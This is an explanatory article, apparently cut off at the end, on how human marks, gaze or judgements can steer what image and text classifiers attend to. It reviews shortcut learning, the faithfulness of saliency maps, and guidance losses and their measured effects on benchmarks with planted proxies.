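# Human guidance of what machine-learning models attend to: when it improves them and where it fails

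## What does it mean for a person to guide a model's attention?

Machine-learning models that sort images or texts learn from labelled examples, such as X-rays with diagnoses or film reviews with verdicts. An ordinary label does not identify which part of the example justifies it, so the training procedure can use anything in the input that correlates with the right answer. In human guidance, a person supplies some of this missing information by marking the relevant part of the input with a box, a click or highlighted words, or by having their gaze recorded. The aim is to change the model's focus, meaning the parts of the input, or the features inside the network, on which its output depends. To find out what guidance adds, researchers compare a guided model with an unguided one that has the same design and is trained on the same data.

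Suppose a classifier is trained to assign X-rays of children's hands to one of five stages of bone development, one of which is pre-puberty. The hospital images its pre-pubertal patients on a particular machine that prints a small tag with the hospital's name in the corner of each film, so the tag appears on every pre-puberty film in the training set and on no others. The classifier can then identify pre-puberty films by detecting the tag, without learning anything about young bone. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such a model on purpose in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by pasting a tag onto all the pre-puberty films in a collection of hand X-rays. To test directly whether a model relied on the tag, they pasted it onto untagged films that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to pre-puberty.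 If more than 85% switched, they classed the model as dependent on the tag.

The tag is a proxy, a cue that a model uses in place of what the task is about because the two went together in training. Proxies are also called shortcuts or spurious cues. Adebayo and colleagues describe such cues as having no meaningful connection to the process that generated the data, and add that it takes domain expertise to decide which cues those are. This is the basic argument for asking people. The pixels don't show that the tag is irrelevant to a child's age, so someone who knows about hands has to point that out.

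Ordinary testing will not expose the fault. Researchers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards, but those films came off the same machines and have the same tags in the same corners. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels or position all pass a test on images of the same kind, so a good score doesn't show which rule the network has learned. When the experimenters moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

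The rules give different results under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. If a hospital prints no tags on its films, the hand classifier has no way to recognise a pre-pubertal hand. If the hospital tags every film in the same way, the classifier will call most of the children pre-pubertal.

Something similar has happened with real X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from two hospital systems. In one, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia; in the other, 1.2% were. They scored the network by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive X-ray above a randomly chosen negative one (random guessing gives 0.5). It reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays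 from a third. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the first test. A second network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two original systems, helped by a metal token that technicians place on the patient at the corner of the image.

The same team then resampled the data so that only the gap in pneumonia rates varied. Widening the gap raised the model's score on familiar films but lowered it at the third system. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on familiar films and 0.732 at the third system. With rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, it scored 0.899 and 0.641.

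The proxy in the hand X-ray is easier to outline than the cues in the chest films because it sits in one corner. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in a chest film could each be used alone to identify the hospital. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols and patient demographics among the sources of such cues. *RoentMod* (2025) proposes another source that nobody could point to on a film, the correlation between one diagnosis and another.

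### Attention weights, attribution maps and gaze

People use the word "attention" for three different quantities, and it is quite possible to change one and leave the others where they were.

Attention weights are part of the model. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models and many image models, cuts the X-ray into patches and revises its description of each patch layer by layer. In each layer, the new description of a patch mixes information from all the patches, and the attention weights set how much comes from each. If the wrist patch takes four tenths of its mixture from the patch with the tag, that weight is 0.4. Some older text networks have a simpler version, with one weight per sentence. These weights may not show what mattered, because later layers may discard what an earlier layer mixed in, and information from the tag may arrive through a third patch.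 Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the claim that attention is interpretable by design needs checking like any other, and point to several papers that cast doubt on it.

An attribution map, or saliency map, is something an analyst computes from a model afterwards. It gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much that part affected the output. In the simplest kind, based on gradients, the analyst runs the hand X-ray through the network and notes the score *s* for pre-puberty. For each pixel *x*ᵢ the question is then how much *s* would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter while all the others stayed the same. If an increase of 0.01 in brightness raises the score by 0.002, the answer for that pixel is 0.2. In symbols the map is

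*A*ᵢ = |∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ|.

A network is a chain of differentiable steps, so one backward pass computes all these derivatives. The analyst then shows the large ones in a bright colour. SmoothGrad refines this by averaging the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of a late layer and scales the result up, so its maps look like soft blobs. LIME doesn't use gradients. It blanks out pieces of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

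Human gaze data records where a person looked and contains no information about the model. It is also an imperfect record of the person's reasons, since a radiologist judging age from a hand X-ray may glance at a tag to check which hand was imaged without using it in that judgment.

Suppose the attribution map for the hand classifier highlights the wrist bones. The map is plausible because it looks right, but it is faithful only if it reflects what the model computes. A map based on gradients can be unfaithful because a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, which can differ from the effect of deleting a tag altogether. If the units that respond to the tag are already at their maximum, making the tag slightly brighter or darker has no effect, so the map stays dark there even though removing the tag would change the classification.

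A map can also suggest that a model relies on a feature it ignores. Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of tagged films with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a similarity scale on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. The similarity was 0.65 for the model that depended on the tag and 0.56 for a model they had verified to ignore it, so anyone shown the second model's map would have had some reason to reject a sound model.

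People's ratings of maps can only measure plausibility because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the map. A map can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately explained the model's output. Researchers can test faithfulness by intervening, for instance by erasing the region that the map ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. Such tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree from one task or model to the next, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still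 describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept a map that is faithful enough for a given model and use, which seems the only workable standard.

Plausibility is also a poor guide to correctness. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two chest X-ray classifiers on data from one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and on films from two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each saliency map was concentrated on the chest and checked whether that separated right from wrong positive findings. For their convolutional network, this measure did no better than chance at the training hospital (0.484, where 0.5 is chance), while the model's own margin of confidence scored 0.646. In Hanoi the maps were somewhat informative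 (0.618), but confidence again did better. The tests used stored images and involved no clinicians. The researchers also point out that in networks of this design, the class activation map is an exact rearrangement of the score it explains. It therefore adds no independent evidence about whether the score is right, which may be a bigger problem than lack of faithfulness.

### When people intervene

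A person can guide a model's attention as early as training. A radiologist outlines the bones on the training films, or crosses out the tag, and the training procedure penalises the model for depending on the wrong region, usually through an extra term in the loss function (the quantity that training minimises). The radiologist can do this once, before training starts, or in rounds. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe working in rounds as a loop in which the system selects an example and shows its prediction with an attribution map, a person corrects either or both, and the model trains again with the correction.

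Review comes after training and before release. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting knee arthritis and has to decide from its explanations whether it is fit for use in a hospital. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag. If she finds this out, she can hold the model back, send it for retraining or try to remove its reliance on the tag. The same team tested with 200 participants whether people in her position do find such faults.

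The remaining opportunity to guide the model comes while it is in use, one case at a time. A radiographer sees that the heat map beside one child's prediction highlights the tag, draws a box around the wrist and asks for a new prediction. This may correct that child's result, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the same fault will recur on the next tagged film and the radiographer will have to notice it again.

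The guidance people give during training is usually absent when the model is in use. Nobody at the new hospital outlines bones before the classifier runs. The training outlines can help there only if they have lastingly changed what the model computes from an unmarked X-ray, which is hard to achieve with only a few hundred pen strokes.

The idea dates back to work on text classification. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the phrases in film reviews that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, and called these phrases rationales. They then trained a linear classifier to be less certain of its verdict when a highlighted phrase was removed. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on 200 held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting roughly doubled the annotators'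 time in most cases, and the team suggested that eye tracking might one day collect rationales without extra annotation time. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, modeled how an annotator chooses what to highlight. Later work used rationales to train the weight that a neural network gives to each sentence. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, did this on the same reviews and got 90.0% accuracy, against 88.5% for a network that learned its sentence weights without rationales. The test reviews had no highlights, so the network had to estimate which sentences were rationales. The difference in accuracy amounts to three of the 200 test reviews, and the team had picked the best of several training runs for each model. Human judges preferred the guided network's chosen sentences for 43% of the reviews and the unguided network's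 for 20%, which is evidence only of how plausible the choices seem to people.

### Three yardsticks

Studies of guidance measure success in three ways. Accuracy on familiar data is the share of correct answers on held-out examples from the same source as the training set. For the hand classifier it is already high, and good guidance might even lower it by removing a cue that worked. Accuracy under distribution shift is measured on films from elsewhere, or on the same films with the tags removed or shuffled among the classes. Agreement with human maps is how well the model's attribution maps match the regions that people marked. A common test is whether the brightest point of the map falls inside the marked region. On a set of Stanford chest X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues report that it did for 57.5% of findings with the better of their two models, and that points chosen by radiologists did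 for 88.8%.

Agreement with human maps is the easiest of these to improve, because training can optimise it directly, but it can improve while accuracy under shift stays flat. Suppose radiologists outline the bones on every training film, and training penalises any attribution outside the outlines. On new films, the maps then highlight the bones. But the machine that printed the tags also produces slightly darker films, so the guided model can recognise the machine from the shade of the wrist, which is inside the outlines. At a hospital with other machines, the model does no better than before. The model may also still rely on the tag. The penalty acts on the map, and training may flatten the gradient at the tag while the answer still depends on it.

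Friedrich and colleagues found this pattern in photographs of skin lesions, some of which show a coloured patch beside the lesion that goes along with the diagnosis. They compared six guidance methods and measured how much of the patch area the attribution map highlighted. A penalty on Grad-CAM maps reduced this figure from 35.2% to 0.9%, but accuracy on test images without patches stayed at 88.4%, and none of the other five methods raised it either. The same penalty had raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 97.4% on handwritten digits with artificial grey squares as the proxy, so the method itself can work. The team suspected that the skin images contained further proxies, such as the dark corners that some of the maps revealed. The patches may also have reduced accuracy only slightly in the first place, but there was no patch-free version of the training data on which to check this. The near-zero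 figure also applies to only one kind of map, since LIME maps of the same guided model still highlighted 34.7% of the patch area.

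## How is human guidance built into training?

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network's answers are poor. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which for one example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct class. If the hand classifier gives the correct stage a probability of 0.8, the loss on that film is 0.223, whether the classifier relied on the bones or on the hospital's tag.

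Most guidance methods add a second term that does depend on where the 0.8 came from:

total loss = task loss + λ × guidance loss.

The guidance loss measures how far an attribution map, or in some networks the attention weights, departs from what a person marked. The weight λ sets how much this loss counts relative to the task loss, which measures errors in the predicted labels. Each training step computes how the total loss would change with each parameter, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. The map must therefore be a differentiable function of the parameters. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM qualify, but LIME does not. Gradient maps are themselves derivatives, so training on them requires second derivatives, which makes each step slower. Unmarked films contribute only their task loss.

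### Penalising the wrong region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, worked from masks of what a network should not use. The mask *A* has a 1 at every pixel that should not matter and a 0 elsewhere, so on a hand film the 1s would cover the tag. The guidance loss is

Σₙ Σᵢ ( *A*ₙᵢ × ∂/∂*x*ₙᵢ Σₖ ln *ŷ*ₙₖ )²,

where *n* runs over films, *i* over pixels and *k* over classes, *x*ₙᵢ is the brightness of a pixel, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to a class. Unmarked pixels drop out because *A* is 0 there. For a marked pixel, the term is the square of how steeply the log-probabilities change with its brightness. The loss is therefore lowest when making the tag slightly brighter or darker changes nothing.

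The team chose to shrink gradients in the wrong region rather than enlarge them in the right one. When an X-ray is an easy case, far from the boundary between two classes, small changes to the bones shouldn't alter the answer, so a small gradient there isn't a fault. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. But held-out films from the same hospital have the same tags, so this method favours a network that uses them. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ until the two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, a value ten times too high or too low did little harm, but a much larger one outweighed the task loss so heavily that the network did no better than guessing.

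One of their tests used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without guidance got 55% of the test digits right, while the same design got 96% on digits without squares. Guided training with the squares masked brought accuracy back to 96%. This laboratory test was unusually convenient because the experimenters had added the squares themselves and could mask every one exactly.

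How many masks a person has to draw depends partly on how training uses them. In a set of tiny colour images that two rules could classify equally well, a network always learned the rule about the corners. It switched to the other rule only when about 1,000 images, or 5% of the set, had masks. When every training batch included some masked images, 50 masked images in total were enough.

Ross and colleagues also had a procedure for cases where nobody can say what is irrelevant. It trains a model, masks the pixels where that model's gradients are largest, trains another model with this mask, and repeats the process. An expert then inspects the models and picks the one with the most sensible reasons. On the digits with squares, the first retrained model reached normal accuracy, though some later ones went back to using the squares. The expert doesn't have to mark irrelevant regions, but does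 have to recognise a good reason from a gradient map, which is hard when single pixels mean little.

### Matching a human distribution

A mask divides the image in two, whereas recorded gaze gives proportions. Suppose a radiologist looking at a hand film spends 0.7 of the time on the wrist, 0.2 on the fingers and 0.1 on the corner with the tag. The model's attention weights for the same three patches are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A common measure of the gap between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With *h* for the human and *m* for the model,

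*D*(*h*‖*m*) = Σᵢ *h*ᵢ ln(*h*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)
= 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5)
= 0.877 − 0.081 − 0.161 = 0.635.

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With λ = 0.001, it adds 0.000635 to the total loss, far less than the task loss of 0.223. Under the rule that the two terms should be equal in size, λ would have to be about 0.35.

The term's slope matters more than its size. Networks normally produce attention weights with a softmax, which takes one score per patch, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. The slope of the divergence with respect to the score of patch *i* is then *m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ, or −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in this example. Training moves against the slope, so it raises the wrist's score, lowers the fingers' score a little and lowers the tag corner's score more. With λ = 1, one step of size 1 on the scores would change the weights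 to about (0.35, 0.29, 0.36) and reduce the divergence to 0.279. With λ = 0.001, the same step would raise the wrist's weight from 0.2 to only 0.200126.

Many such steps can add up unless the task loss opposes them, which it will as long as attention to the tag helps the model get the training labels right. But once the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the task loss has fallen to 0.001, and the guidance term is of similar size. A small guidance weight may therefore have most of its effect late in training, after the model has already learned to use the tag.

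The order of the two distributions also matters. In this example, *D*(*h*‖*m*) is 0.635 and *D*(*m*‖*h*) is 0.676. *D*(*h*‖*m*) becomes large when the model gives little attention to a patch that the person looked at. *D*(*m*‖*h*) becomes large when the model attends to a patch that the person ignored, which makes it stricter for suppressing a tag. It is infinite if the human value there is exactly zero, so hard-edged masks need a small constant added to them.

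All this concerns the attention weights, but a model can have human-like weights without using what they select. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) found this problem in models that answer questions about photographs. These models detect objects, assign an attention weight to each and compute an answer from the weighted mixture and the question. The team blanked out one object at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. The ranking of objects by this change correlated at only 0.10 with their ranking by attention weight, compared with 0.48 for a ranking by gradients. A loss on the attention weights has no direct effect on the later layers, which can still answer from the wording of the question.

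### Ranking losses

Selvaraju and colleagues therefore trained on gradients. Their method, HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), first gives each detected object a human score, which compares the average intensity of a human attention map inside the object's box with the average outside. The network's score α for the object is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the object's features. The two scales don't match, because human scores lie between 0 and 1 and gradients have no limits, so HINT compares only the order. It finds every pair of objects that the network ranks the other way round from the human map and adds up the gaps:

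guidance loss = Σ |α(*r*′) − α(*r*)| over all misordered pairs (*r*′, *r*).

If the three numbers from the hand film were gradient scores, all three pairs would be in the wrong order and the loss would be 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6. The loss would drop to zero at (0.36, 0.33, 0.31), where the order is right but the divergence from the radiologist's gaze is still 0.252. So a ranking loss is more lenient than a divergence, which seems reasonable given how rough human maps are. The gradients depend on every layer between the objects and the answer, so training on them changes those layers as well. On a test set whose answer frequencies differed from those in the training set, HINT raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, while applying the same ranking loss to attention weights left it unchanged.

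Even the order may be more than people can supply. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, asked only for a set of objects that probably includes the important one. Write *S*(*a*, *v*) for the sensitivity of answer *a* to object *v*, again a sum of gradients, *c* for the correct answer and *I* for the suggested set. Their first loss is

min over *v* in *I* of Σ max( *S*(*c*, *u*) − *S*(*c*, *v*), 0 ), summed over all objects *u* outside *I*.

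It is zero when at least one suggested object influences the correct answer as much as or more than each object outside the set. With the wrist as the only suggestion, the hand film would give (0.3 − 0.2) + (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.4.

The second loss deals with a fault that HINT doesn't address. Asked what a man is eating, a model in their paper answered "hot dog", the commoner answer in training, although the object that most influenced this answer was the banana in his hand. A map for the correct answer would look fine. Wu and Mooney take *v*\*, the suggested object that best satisfies the first loss, and the set *B* of up to five wrong answers that the model currently ranks above the correct one. They then minimise

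Σ *w*(*a*) × ( *S*(*a*, *v*\*) − *S*(*c*, *v*\*) ), summed over the answers *a* in *B*,

so that the banana comes to favour "banana" over "hot dog". The factor *w*(*a*) is small for near-synonyms of the correct answer, such as "cattle" for "cow", and the whole term vanishes once the correct answer ranks first. The suggested set came from human attention maps, from written explanations or simply from the nouns in the question and answer. The three versions ended up within about one percentage point of each other on the shifted test, although the last one needs no extra work from anybody.

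### Losses for boxes

A box around an object is quicker to draw than an outline, but it also takes in some background. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, looked for a loss that tolerates this. Their energy loss is the negative of the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box:

guidance loss = − Σᵢ *M*ᵢ*A*ᵢ⁺ / Σᵢ *A*ᵢ⁺,

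where *M*ᵢ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and *A*ᵢ⁺ is the attribution of pixel *i* with negative values set to zero.

Some earlier work instead used an L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the box mask and the map after dividing the map by its largest value. Suppose a box covers a patch of bone and a patch of background, and leaves out a third patch. With the patches in that order, the maps (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) both have an energy loss of −0.9, so the energy loss allows the model to focus on the bone. The L1 loss is 0.37 for the first map and 0.07 for the second, so it pushes the model to spread its attributions over the whole box, including the background. Another earlier option, a per-pixel cross-entropy, rewards attribution inside the box but doesn't explicitly penalize attribution outside it, so it is poorly suited to stopping a model from relying on a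 tag.

Rao and colleagues compared these losses, and a generalised form of the penalty from Ross and colleagues, on two large collections of everyday photographs. The energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification and the share of attribution inside the boxes, and the L1 loss gave the best overlap between map and box. Both results are expected, since each loss resembles the measure it did best on. Images with exact outlines give a better argument for the energy loss. It put more of the attribution inside the boxes on the object itself than the L1 loss did, though training had used only boxes.

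Models that focused more on the objects usually lost some accuracy. The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, and in both sets a person standing nearby is real evidence of a bicycle. Some configurations improved both focus and accuracy, raising the F1 score, a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, by up to 1.4 points.

### Changing the data instead of the loss

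A person's marks can also go into the training data. Teso and Kersting proposed this in 2019 under the name "counterexamples", and it works with any model and any kind of map. As Friedrich and colleagues describe it, a person marks the part of the image that should not matter, and the software adds copies of the image with that part altered and the label unchanged. It can fill the part with random values, a fixed alternative, or the same part of another training image of the same class. The last option would be useless for the hand films, because all the other pre-puberty films also have a tag in that corner.

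Filling the corner with noise forces the classifier to learn something about young bone, because the altered copies have no tag. But the tagged originals stay in the training set, and no film of any other stage has a tag. Nothing in the data contradicts the rule that a tag means pre-puberty, so the classifier may keep using the tag when it is present. It would then work at a hospital that prints no tags but fail at one that tags every film. Someone would have to paste tags onto films of the other stages to break the rule.

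### The interactive loop

People rarely know all of a model's proxies before training. They can find them through the loop described earlier, in which a person corrects a model in rounds, usually called explanatory interactive learning. With the hand classifier, the system first selects a film, at random or by a rule. A common rule is to pick the films the classifier is least certain about, but this suits missing labels better than proxies, because the classifier tends to be most confident on films that have a tag. If the attribution map then highlights the corner, the radiologist marks it, even when the predicted stage is right. An ordinary labelling tool has no place to enter such a correction. The software turns the mark into a mask for the loss or an altered copy for the data, adds it to the training set and retrains the classifier. The loop ends when the budget for corrections runs out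 or the classifier is good enough.

*Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a web application that lets users correct a network's attention and retrain it. The application shows each image with its Grad-CAM map. The user left-clicks the centre of a region that the network should use, right-clicks one that it should not, and middle-clicks to cancel. After going through a batch, the user presses a button to retrain the network and load the next batch, and repeats this until satisfied with the result. The system selects images by how the network's feature maps are distributed, so that the user doesn't have to correct the same mistake repeatedly. In one example, the network recognised boats by the waves around them. The paper also reports a user study in which clicking took less time and effort than drawing polygon outlines.

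Interactive Attention Alignment saves effort by splitting the correction into two steps. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024) describe its training method, GRADIA, in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*. People first give yes-or-no judgements to identify images where the model's answer is wrong or its attention map is unreasonable, and then provide full maps to train on.

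Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods for the retraining step. No people took part. Software marked the images, selection was random, and in the main tests every training image was marked from the start, so the comparison provides little evidence about the loop as a whole. The methods were the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, the same penalty on Grad-CAM maps and on influence functions (estimates of how much individual training examples affected the model), contextual decomposition (which penalises the marked region's separate contribution to the output), counterexamples, and a simplified HINT that replaces the ranking loss with the squared difference between map and mask.

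On pictures of clothing with grey squares as the proxy, the unguided network scored 58.3%, and a network given only pictures without squares scored 89.1%. The table gives the change from the unguided score, in percentage points, for three kinds of marks. Correct marks cover the whole square, partial marks cover its top half, and arbitrary marks cover an unimportant area. Simplified HINT rewards attribution instead of penalising it, so its marks cover the clothing.

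| Method | Correct marks | Partial marks | Arbitrary marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Influence-function penalty | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| Contextual decomposition | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| Simplified HINT | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

The last column is the best guide to whether the gains come from the marks themselves. Contextual decomposition kept two thirds of its gain when the marks were meaningless, and nearly all of it on the handwritten digits (17.8 of 18.2 points). Friedrich and colleagues call its rationale questionable for this reason. With influence functions, meaningless marks made the model much worse. The plain gradient penalty produced a large gain with correct marks and almost none with meaningless ones, which is the desired result.

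Friedrich and colleagues also conclude that partial marks do nearly as well as complete ones. This holds for most methods on the digits but less well on the clothing, where the influence-function penalty lost almost half its gain. Counterexamples lost most of their gain on both sets because the altered copies still contained half of the square. For HINT, the team suspects that rewarding the right region isn't enough to stop a model from relying on a proxy, which would explain the −0.1 in its row but not the +21.0.

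The methods also differed in how many corrections they needed. A few dozen were enough for the gradient penalty, while counterexamples took considerably more. In a further test, guidance began only after the networks had trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), which is closer to how the loop would run in practice. The networks still recovered with four of the six methods, but not with the influence-function penalty or contextual decomposition.

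### What the marks cost

The forms of guidance differ in how much work they take and in how much they leave unsaid.

| Form | What the person does | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn mask | Traces the outline of a region | Which property of the region matters |
| Box | Drags a rectangle | Which part of the rectangle is the object |
| Click | Points at the centre of a right or wrong region | How far the region extends |
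| Yes-or-no judgement | Accepts or rejects the model's own map | Where the right region is, if the answer is no |
| Highlighted words | Marks phrases while reading | Whether the unmarked words mattered too |
| Gaze | Works as usual in front of an eye tracker | Whether a glance was a reason |
| Mouse traces | Nothing beyond the labelling itself | Whether the cursor was anywhere near the evidence |

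Highlighting adds work even though the annotator is already reading the text, as the film reviews showed. Mouse traces add the least work, since a labelling tool can log them in the background, but people leave the cursor wherever it is out of the way. For the maps used in HINT, people received a blurred photograph and a question, and used the mouse to sharpen one region after another until they could answer. These traces show what someone needed to see, which is better evidence than where the cursor rested, but collecting them is a separate task that somebody has to pay for. Maps existed for about 6% of the question-answering data, and a quarter of them were enough for most of HINT's gain.

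Rao and colleagues tested how few boxes were needed and how precise they had to be. With boxes on 1% of the training photographs in one collection (25 images), the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. With boxes on 10%, the results were close to those with boxes on every image. When the team enlarged the boxes by 10, 25 and 50%, results barely changed with the energy loss but got markedly worse with the L1 loss, as one would expect from a loss that encourages attribution to fill the box.

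Those figures measure agreement with the boxes. To test accuracy under shift, Rao and colleagues used constructed images of birds. In the training set, every landbird appears over land and every waterbird over water. In the test set, half the birds have the other background. Training with the energy loss and boxes on 1% of the training images raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 43.4% to 56.1%, averaged over four runs. That is a real gain from very little work, but it is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The team then trained the network to classify the background instead, using the area outside the boxes as the approved region. Accuracy on the hardest group rose again, from 56.6% to 62.8%. The boxes alone don't show whether the relevant region is inside or outside them, so a person has to specify that along with the task.

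Lee and colleagues' method, CRAYON, reduced the work to one judgement per image. It starts from a trained model and shows people the model's attribution map for a training image. For bird photographs, people judged whether the strong highlight was mainly on the bird. For portraits, where the task was to detect a smile, they judged whether they could tell from the highlighted part if the person was smiling. Almost 6,000 paid online workers took part across three data sets. Two people judged each map, and CRAYON used the map as guidance only if they agreed.

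Let *M* be the original map, scaled so that its largest value is 1, and *M*′ the map of the model during retraining. The guidance losses for one image are

after a yes: Σᵢ *M*′ᵢ (1 − *M*ᵢ)
after a no: Σᵢ *M*′ᵢ *M*ᵢ

If a person approves an attribution map, the loss penalises attribution outside the areas it highlighted, so the model keeps attending to the same places. If the person rejects the map, the loss penalises attribution in the highlighted areas, and the new attribution may go anywhere else. The weight on the loss for approved maps was ten million for the bird photographs, while the penalty in most experiments by Ross and colleagues had a weight of 1,000. These weights are meaningless without the scale of the loss they multiply, so copying one from another paper is a bad idea.

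In this test, 240 of the 4,795 bird training images were exceptions to the rule about backgrounds. CRAYON raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background from 28.4% to 72.3%. The box method of Rao and colleagues reached 66.4%, GRADIA 60.9% and the gradient penalty 54.0%, although these methods used the exact regions supplied with the data. On the portraits, where hair colour was the proxy, CRAYON reached 83.3%, while the box method reached 33.3%, barely above the original model's 32.6%. A rectangle around the eyes and mouth also covers the nose and cheeks, where hair often falls. Lee and colleagues suggest that CRAYON also did better because a graded map from the model itself is an easier target than a mask of zeros and ones.

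Judgements on about 500 of the bird images brought the worst-group accuracy to 69.7%. The paper swaps this figure with the average over the groups, 83.6%, but the worst group's accuracy can't be higher than the average. The judgements also helped a different network design, which improved from 66.2% to 76.7% with guidance from the first network's maps. A companion method applies the same kind of question to single units inside the network.

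Approvals were more useful than rejections. Worst-group accuracy on the birds was 67.4% with only the maps that people had approved and 46.6% with only the rejected ones. CRAYON therefore needs a model that focuses on the right region at least some of the time, so that people have some maps to approve. If a hand classifier used the tag on every pre-puberty film, people would reject all its maps for that class, and somebody would still have to point out the bones.

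### Maps from vision-language models

The methods described so far all date from before 2025 and need a person to mark or judge individual images. A newer approach gets the maps from a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures paired with text and can locate what a phrase describes. Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, prompted such a model with "digit" to produce a map for every training image, then trained a small image classifier to match these maps. Their guidance loss is the divergence in its stricter direction, *D*(*m*‖*h*), with the machine-made map replacing the human one. The classifier trained on this loss alone for the first 11 or 13 of 30 epochs and used the labels only afterwards. This order should make the classifier less likely to learn a proxy before it has learned to follow the maps.

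On the digits with grey squares, the classifier reached 96.2% accuracy, compared with 52.8% without guidance and 99.0% for the gradient penalty with hand-specified masks. In a second, harder set, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test images reversed the colours. The unguided classifier scored 0.1%, and so did the gradient penalty, because its masks cover the background and the colour is on the digit itself. Yang and colleagues' classifier reached 64.9%.

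Yang and colleagues describe their method as free of annotation, which is true of the individual images. But the prompts for the first set listed "corner", "patch" and "corner patch" as background, so somebody had already found the proxy. For the coloured digits, the team trimmed each map to a thin band along the digit's outline to favour shape over colour, and they give no separate result without the trimming. In both cases, a person who knew the proxy spent a few minutes providing guidance that would otherwise have required thousands of masks. This saves a lot of time when the proxy is known, but it doesn't help find one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the vision-language model may also have its own biases. Both of their data sets consist of small images of digits.

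## Do guided models outperform unguided ones?

Guided models usually outperform unguided ones, but often by only a few points, and some kinds of guidance make a model worse. In most of the tests described so far, researchers had planted the proxy themselves, as a grey square or a misleading background, so they could mark it exactly. Guidance from game players, drivers, robot operators, radiologists and iris examiners is less exact. It is mostly recorded gaze, and often nobody knows which cues the model would have used without it.

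Papers on human guidance tend to lead with a large gain over rival systems. Those systems usually also differ in their networks and training data, so it is more useful to compare the same model with and without guidance. Some papers come close to this comparison but don't include it.

### Game players and simulated drivers

In imitation learning, a model learns to act by copying recorded human actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, uses each recorded image as an input and the person's action as its label. The model can learn proxies as easily as any classifier. Suppose the camera in a demonstration car shows the dashboard. The brake indicator is on whenever the driver brakes, so the model may learn to brake when the indicator is on instead of when the traffic light is red. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tested whether the demonstrator's gaze can prevent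 this kind of mistake.

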